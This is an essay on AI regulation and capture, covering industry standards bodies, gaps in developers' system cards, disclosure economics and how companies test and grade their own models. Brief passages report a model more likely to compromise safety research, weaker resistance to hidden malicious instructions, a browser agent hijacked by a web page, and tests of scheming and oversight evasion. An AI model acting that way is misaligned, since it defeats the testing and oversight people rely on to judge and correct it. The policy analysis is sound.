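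Looser rules can favour large companies too. Tech Policy Press argues that if EU law lets companies train AI on sensitive data with "appropriate" safeguards, small firms will struggle to document what is appropriate, while dominant firms will be free to process such data at scale.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has driven developers out of the market or kept new ones from entering. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, New York's law is not yet in force, and Colorado never enforced its original act. The success of Moonshot, a Chinese company whose July 2026 model almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, is weak evidence about the costs facing a startup in California. Better evidence would be developers keeping their revenue or training runs just below a threshold, or withdrawing models from one state while selling them in others.

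### Philanthropic money and effective altruism

Critics also accuse donors in the effective altruism movement of filling AI policy with people who consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters hold this view of AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had financed fellowships that placed AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI research at think tanks, including RAND.

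A fellow whom a donor pays to work for a legislator is a clear case of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. But philanthropists are not the regulated industry, so their influence is not regulatory capture unless it also serves a company. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic is a possible link. To establish capture, a critic would still need to show that the fellows or think tanks obtained a rule that helped Anthropic and harmed the public. The final version of SB 53 dropped the outside audits that many AI safety groups wanted.

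Critics have also accused the organisations that test models of being too close to the movement and the developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some of this criticism targets people at METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. The criticism Curi describes concerns relationships, not errors in METR's findings. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit.

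### Safety research as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make almost the opposite of Sacks's accusation. They argue that companies can use safety techniques to steer governments away from binding law and toward voluntary standards. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn land in front of a wildfire to stop it spreading.

Their main example is the safety evaluation. A developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has crossed a threshold, and presents the tests as rigorous enough for people to rely on the promise. When a legislature proposes a binding rule, the developer replies that the science of testing is still too immature. Companies and governments then pay for more research, which makes the tests more credible and gives legislators a reason to wait. Anthropic, for instance, cited the "nascency" of the science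 in its response to SB 1047 as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had used similar language with the US government in 2023.

Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in open-source AI. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, saying it was important to innovation. The final act exempted some open-source software, but not high-risk systems. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted open-source exceptions in SB 1047. The same exemption can cover both a small open-weight developer and one of the world's largest companies.

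Automated safety methods can also make outside oversight seem unnecessary. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, one AI system checks another's answers against written principles. According to Yew and Judge, documents from the European Parliament's archive unit said the method "ensures" that the AI follows the rules, but a training method can't guarantee that.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail or that companies promote them insincerely. They show that the companies' arguments suit the companies' own interests, but they seldom trace a change in the law to one of those arguments. The science of testing may also really have been too young in 2024. SB 53 partly fits their account because it lets large developers write their own safety frameworks. But it also makes those frameworks enforceable, so the earlier voluntary promises became a step toward binding law.

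### An industry regulator for AI

In July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up an AI standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

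In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Industry would provide most of the money, and the body would consult developers on the first tests until it had the staff to write its own. Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

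Hassabis would exempt startups whose models fall below the benchmarks, while a startup that built a frontier model cheaply would face the same tests as Google. Testing that startup would close the safety gap left by a revenue threshold. But it would also bring back the fixed cost of compliance for the small companies most likely to challenge the largest ones.

Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, warns that its members could draw the boundary to suit themselves. He would have a government supervisor set the threshold, let member companies elect the industry's board seats, and give independent members a majority of two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) A charge on computing providers would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without a vote, and US businesses that used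 foreign open-weight models would have to pay for compliance. Thomas suggests a public registry of tested models to limit that cost.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and that a former FINRA enforcement chief said some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. A consultancy that advises securities litigators found that FINRA did not apply a new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear route from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of compliance. Sacks, by contrast, thought a FINRA for AI had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

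The Trump administration considered a standards body under the SEC, but a draft executive order failed to win enough internal support. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies then planned to set up their own body by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers remained unclear.

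This plan would copy FINRA's industry funding but not its oversight by a federal agency that can overrule it. Three competitors could then set the standards for everyone else, or make them too weak to change anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems the testers find.

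The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has similar gaps. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside evaluations and regular meetings to develop standards, but sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise them, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

### Ball's competing certifiers

Ball thinks having a single regulator is part of the problem. Its staff tend to defer to the better-informed companies, and other interest groups can capture it too. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose work to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. For instance, they might persuade it to require a licensed professional to review AI advice that competes with their own.

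Ball instead proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The idea builds on the work of Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, whom Sacks later attacked. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argued that government regulation moves too slowly to keep up with AI.

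Competition could also reward the most lenient certifier, since developers choose who certifies them. Yew and Judge compare industry-backed AI testing to credit rating, where agencies had a reason to give good ratings because the banks that issued the bonds paid them. Ball relies on government oversight and other safeguards to keep certifiers from competing on leniency. But to spot a lenient certifier, a government would need much of the expertise that Ball doubts it can acquire.

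The protection from lawsuits could also favour large developers. Suppose that each year certification costs $5 million and misuse claims cost a developer an average of 50 cents per user. A developer with 100 million users would avoid $50 million in claims by getting certified. One with a million users would avoid only $500,000, so it would not get certified and would remain exposed to lawsuits.

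## What companies publish about model safety and what they leave out

Anyone who wants to regulate AI developers, whether through a state law, a federal agency or Ball's private certifiers, needs to know how dangerous the models are. Most public information about those dangers comes from system cards, safety frameworks and launch announcements, which the developers write themselves. Several research groups have compared these documents with what outsiders would need to judge a model's risks and found large gaps.

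### From a test result to a headline

Suppose a developer measures how often its old and new models help users who ask for assistance with fraud.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 4% | 2% |
| Long conversations | 5% | 11% |

The raw results are thousands of transcripts. An internal report summarizes them as these four percentages, perhaps with a warning that the testers had only three days for the long conversations. Managers who read only the report can't check whether the testers counted a half-useful answer as help.

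The company might publish the short-conversation figures in the system card and call long conversations "an area for further work", leaving out the warning and the one number that got worse. In the launch post, it calls the new model "our safest yet" and gives no numbers. Reporters repeat the phrase, and a headline writer may cut "the company says". Nobody has clearly lied, because the new model is safer in short conversations.

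A legislator who wants to know whether the new model will lead to more fraud can't find out from the launch post, because the answer depends on how fraudsters use the model. If a fifth of their attempts are long conversations, the new model helps with 3.8% of attempts and the old one with 4.2%. If half are long, the figures are 6.5% and 4.5%. The new model is worse whenever long conversations make up more than a quarter of attempts. That is quite possible, since determined fraudsters tend to persist. The legislator would also need to know how many attempts there are and how much harm each one does. Companies write launch posts to win customers, who mostly want to know what the product can do.

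Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported worsening safety results beneath a reassuring headline, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling self-harm risks. Simula's researchers found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

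In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's "High" cybersecurity rating. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own safety framework. The introduction did not mention this. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

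### Why silence should count as bad news

In theory, companies should gain little by leaving out bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why using the example of a seller of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100, and may be vague about the number but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

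Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result, which economists call unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, everyone will assume the others average 2.9. Students with grades between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of the silent group to 2.45. This continues until nobody has a reason to stay silent.

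If unravelling worked for AI, legislators would assume the worst about every missing test, and companies would publish their results to correct that assumption. Legislators would then need only a law against lying, not one requiring companies to publish.

But the theory assumes that the audience can check what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our safest model yet" is much closer to the doctor's boast. Outsiders can verify a test score only if they can repeat the test. Simula's researchers found that they could not repeat the tests behind several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Some of these results depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems, very large computing budgets or model settings that the company does not offer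 to the public.

### When outsiders cannot tell who has evidence

Unravelling also requires the audience to know that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when disclosing it would do their company no commercial harm. One reason he gave is that investors may not know whether the managers have any information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

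Suppose every AI model has a safety level between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely. Each developer has evidence of its model's level with probability q. Developers can't fake evidence, and each wants outsiders to rate its model as highly as possible.

A developer without evidence has to stay silent. One with evidence will publish it only if the model's level is higher than the rating that outsiders give to silent developers. Call that rating t. If outsiders are sensible, t will equal the average safety level of all the silent developers' models. A share 1 − q of developers are silent because they have no evidence, and their models average ½. Another share, qt, have evidence that their models are below t, and those models average t/2. This gives:

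t = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

The solution is t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q. If three quarters of developers have evidence, t is one third and half of all developers are silent. Half of the silent developers have nothing to publish, and the rest are hiding results that average one sixth. Outsiders rate the models of all silent developers at one third, which is double the true average for those hiding results but below the true average of one half for those without evidence.

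| Developers with evidence (q) | Rating of silent developers (t) | Silent because they have no evidence | Silent because the evidence is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 1% | 9% |

In this model, hiding evidence is most common when 75% of developers have it. A law that required more companies to test their models, but not to publish the results, could therefore increase hiding at first. Requiring every company to list the tests it had run, even without the scores, would work better, because outsiders would then know which companies had evidence and were withholding it.

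Frontier developers test their models, but outsiders often don't know which tests they ran. If a system card has no figure for fraud in long conversations, a reader can't tell whether the developer withheld a bad result or never tested for it.

People may also trust silence too much even when they know that someone has the facts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could either reveal it to another or stay silent. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Legislators get very little such feedback, because they may vote on an AI bill once and never learn what a company left out.

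### Missing details in system cards

The best-documented gaps concern tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to interpret such tests.

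At least one card fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. No card met the other 7. For instance, none gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have disproved the company's conclusions. All three cards came out before the checklist, so newer ones may be better. But Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so most others at the time were probably worse.

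Missing details like these can change what a result means. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, so o3 looked no more capable than o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version after the card came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement.

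Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published studies to the comparison. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, so that comparison favors the model. A reader of Google's model card would have learned that the new model was somewhat better than the last one, but not that it was already performing at an expert's level.

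Anthropic's card described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. It included no example question, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack.

System cards also rarely explain how outside testers worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they covered several subjects, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they got the job and who paid them. Only three reports covered that last subject at all. Reports by outside groups, including the UK's government institute, also left it out, so companies' desire to look good can't be the only reason.

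### Models and products without their own cards

Sometimes a company releases a much more capable system without a new model card. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

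The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked a further question, the company said it had also run more safety evaluations, which had shown the update to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with its own model card, and Gallagher infers from the timing and the jump in performance that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one. This inference contradicts Google's account. Even if Google's account is correct, the company disclosed the additional evaluations only after it was asked a second time.

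The gap is wider for AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or making purchases. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, in which researchers from several universities examined 30 leading agents using information available up to the end of 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no data from outside testing.

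Developers often publish safety tests of the underlying model instead. Leon Staufer, who led the index, argues that this is not enough, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, its memory and how it plans. For example, researchers found in 2025 that a malicious web page could hijack a browser agent and make it carry out commands. Yet 64% of the index's safety-related entries were missing for browser agents, compared with 43% for chatbots. Developers published much more about what their agents could do, as Dye's theory would predict of companies that publish selectively. But they may also have published little about safety because they ran few safety tests.

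### Rating the developers

Two indices try to compare whole companies. One, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their largest government contracts. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

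The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The drop doesn't show that companies became much more secretive, because the researchers had made the index stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. The set of companies also changed. However, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. The number of companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell from 14 to seven, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

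Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Grossman's theory predicts instead that a company with good answers should want to give them. The researchers also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

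The index measures openness, so IBM's 95 points do not show that its models are safe. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade safety practices as well as openness in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

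The experts found three gaps at almost every company:

- None had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model made people better at causing serious harm.
- Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.
- Companies had done little to examine the risks of using models internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it indicated that some outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

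The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, which affects the index. One indicator rewards companies that endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and another covers their positions on AI safety laws. One of the seven experts is the president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. But the two indicators are among ten in one of six equally weighted categories, so they probably explain little of the low overall grades. The three gaps depend less on the institute's politics, because a company that had run such a trial could refute the first gap by publishing the trial.

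More fundamentally, the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. It also found it hard to distinguish companies with poor safety practices from those that disclose little about good ones. Dye's investors face the same difficulty with silent managers. Even an expert panel with a 35-question survey could not resolve it, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey.

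Social harms get even less attention in developers' own reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The study covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact.

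Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better than developers did. But they can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where the training data came from or how much the model cost to build. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that they often give these disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or a law requires them. Some gaps may therefore come from neglect rather than an attempt to hide bad results. The effect on legislators is much the same, but neglect is weaker evidence of capture, because Carpenter and Moss's standard requires the industry to act on purpose.

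### Good reasons for secrecy

Some information should stay out of system cards. The answers to a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and details of how a company protects its model's weights could help a thief steal them. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Trade secrets are a harder case, because secrecy protects the company more than the public. A developer that explains how it trained a model may save its rivals months of work. Smith shows how such costs can keep companies silent even when everyone knows they have evidence. In the example with safety levels from 0 to 1, suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 0.1. Developers below 0.2 will then stay silent, and outsiders will rate them all at 0.1, their average. A developer at 0.15 would raise its rating by only 0.05 by publishing,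 less than the 0.1 it would lose. Cost explains most of this silence, although the silent developers are still the least safe.

Companies can often protect a secret without hiding the whole result. They can black out the dangerous part of an example question, as OpenAI has done, or publish one question and keep the rest private. They can also let an outside expert see the full test and vouch for it. Reed and colleagues gave companies credit for information withheld on security grounds if an outsider vouched for it in this way. Several developers already share more details with government institutes than they publish.

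Concerns about security and trade secrets do not explain many of the gaps researchers found. The expert scores missing from Google's card came from published studies. Terrorists would gain nothing, and competitors little, from learning how many times a company ran a test, whether it retested an updated model or who paid the evaluators. IBM's high score also suggests that a company can be far more open and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and faces less pressure than the frontier developers to guard its methods.

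### What the law now requires

Until recently, companies could decide whether to publish any of this. California, New York and the EU have since turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, although New York's are not yet in force. The EU's Code of Practice binds only the developers that signed it, but others must comply with the AI Act in some other way.

| | What large developers must publish | What they must send to officials | Who checks it |
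|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; confidential summaries of the risks from internal use | No required outside audit; the state can fine violations |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | A state regulator that can write and enforce rules |
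| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risks | Full framework, model reports and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission, plus outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions |

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage outright lies, but officials have no routine way to check a published figure against the test records. A false figure might come to light only if an employee reported it or an accident led to an investigation. Gallagher argues that these laws leave companies to decide what their frameworks contain and to verify their own compliance. The criticism fits California better than the EU, whose code requires some outside evaluation.

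Companies can also limit what the law covers by publishing two sets of promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Keeping them out of the binding document reduces the risk of a fine, so even a careful company has a reason to split its promises.

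Illinois has gone further than California in checking developers. Its SB 315 requires independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the few real ways to hold developers to account, provided that officials enforce the requirement.

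## How companies test and grade their own models

Even a complete and accurate system card describes tests that the developer chose, ran and interpreted. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of this arrangement because of its record in other industries. A developer can reach a reassuring verdict without misreporting any numbers, because reasonable tests of the same model can give different results.

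### Six decisions behind a verdict

In its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three of the company's danger thresholds, which covered serious cyberattacks, dangerous biological information and the evasion of human oversight. Google then described its safeguards and called the model safe to use.

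This was a fairly frank verdict. Google could have reached a milder one without writing anything false if it had made any one of six decisions differently.

| Decision | A choice that would have made Argon look safer |
|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Skip evasion of oversight, so that there is no result to report |
| Which version to test | Test only the version with safeguards, which refuses more requests |
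| How much elicitation to do | Give the model one attempt at each task instead of many |
| What counts as a pass | Give a warning only if tests prove that the model has crossed a threshold |
| Who interprets an unclear result | Leave it to a manager who treats mixed evidence as no evidence |
| Who may overrule the safety staff | Let an executive approve the release, and leave the staff's objection out of the report |

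Developers choose very different risks to test. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the tests seven companies had reported for weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own goals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had reported tests for all four risks. Meta had covered only weapons and cyberattacks, without giving numbers, and xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu had reported nothing. A company can also decide that a model needs no safety report. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", though it promoted the model as more capable than its predecessor GPT-4o, according to Fortune.

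Developers also choose which older model to compare a new one with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google compared Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

Elicitation can change a score greatly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. It will complete about 20% of such tasks if it gets one attempt at each, and about 89% if it gets ten. Both figures are accurate, but the second better reflects what a real hacker could do, since a hacker can try ten times.

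A developer that sets its own safety limit can also decide when the limit applies. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not cover a coding model. OpenAI similarly defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that its framework required the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Under this interpretation, a model could need the safeguards without any test triggering the requirement.

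Some results are unclear even to careful testers. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Anthropic says it added safeguards as a precaution in such cases. Another company could have looked at the same evidence and reported, accurately, that no test had shown that the model exceeded the threshold.

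Google relies on what it calls "holistic" assessments for some of Argon's risks, in which staff run a range of tests and then form an overall judgement. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the practical decisions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's policy specifies who decides,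 but the Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes leave this unclear.

### Five tests and a free choice

Suppose a model is over a danger threshold, and its developer could test for this in five defensible ways. Each test has a 40% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others.

If the developer commits to one design and reports the result, it will wrongly report a pass 40% of the time. If it can instead try all five and report any that the model passed, it has no pass to report only when every design detects the danger. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8%, so the developer can report a pass 92% of the time.

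Tests can also raise false alarms. The last column below assumes that each design wrongly flags a safe model 20% of the time.

| Rule for a pass | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One design, chosen in advance | 40% | 80% |
| Any one of the five | 92% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of the five | 32% | 94% |
| All five | 1% | 33% |

If a legislator initially thinks the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a pass on one test design chosen in advance lowers that chance to 33%. If the developer picked the design after seeing five results, the chance falls only to 48%. In the second case the pass is almost no evidence of safety, but the system card could look the same in both.

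A company's tests can make its model look safer than it is even if nobody cheats. A team might run a test, get an alarming result, look for a flaw and find a real one, such as a badly worded question. It then fixes the flaw and tests again. If the team would not have looked as hard for flaws after a pass, the errors it misses will mostly make the model look safer.

The 92% figure assumes that the five designs err independently. Real tests often share blind spots, which lowers the figure. If all five missed exactly the same dangers, choosing among them would make no difference and the figure would be 40%. But a developer can also vary the questions, the number of attempts and the pass mark, which may give it far more than five options.

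Registering a test's design in advance prevents a developer from choosing the design after seeing the results. Before testing, the developer would give an outside body a dated document naming the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the person who will judge unclear answers. It would then have to publish the result, good or bad. It could still run other tests but would have to label them as additions, so readers could see if the model had failed the registered one.

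Medical research offers some evidence that this matters. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their trials and main outcomes. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care had also improved, making it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

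Registration would not change the chosen design's 40% error rate, and a developer could try all five designs privately before registering the one that gave the best results. To prevent that, the outside body would need records of every test on the model. Fixed designs can also go out of date while a model is in training. A developer could be allowed to amend its plan for this reason, as long as it filed the amendment before seeing the results.

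### How developers have changed their own standards

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, came close to registration because it specified tests in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic also dropped a rule on how much computing power to spend on elicitation and lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led staff to favor frequent tests over good ones.

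These reasons are sensible, and each change also gave Anthropic more discretion. The same is true of a change in May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter "ASL-3" protections to defend against sophisticated insiders. It first applied those protections to a model that same month. Anthropic argued that very few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

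Promises to pause have weakened too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped what it had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two main situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all competitors with such a model have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it might also pause in other cases.

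Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that governments had acted slowly and that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger. It kept its existing protections and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund note that the old promise already had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They were at first fairly hostile to the 2026 change, but concluded that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They still worry that other developers will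 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave as a reason that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a threshold that would force a company to stop selling its best product gives it a strong incentive to prefer whichever of five test designs the model passes. Anthropic reduced that incentive by weakening the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous, which also removed much of the protection the admission was supposed to trigger.

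Some people had relied on the old promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Replying to a similar complaint, Karnofsky said he had always expected major changes and had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

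Anthropic continues to adjust its thresholds, including one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It said the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The definition also affects outside scrutiny, because Anthropic guarantees an external review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a model over this threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

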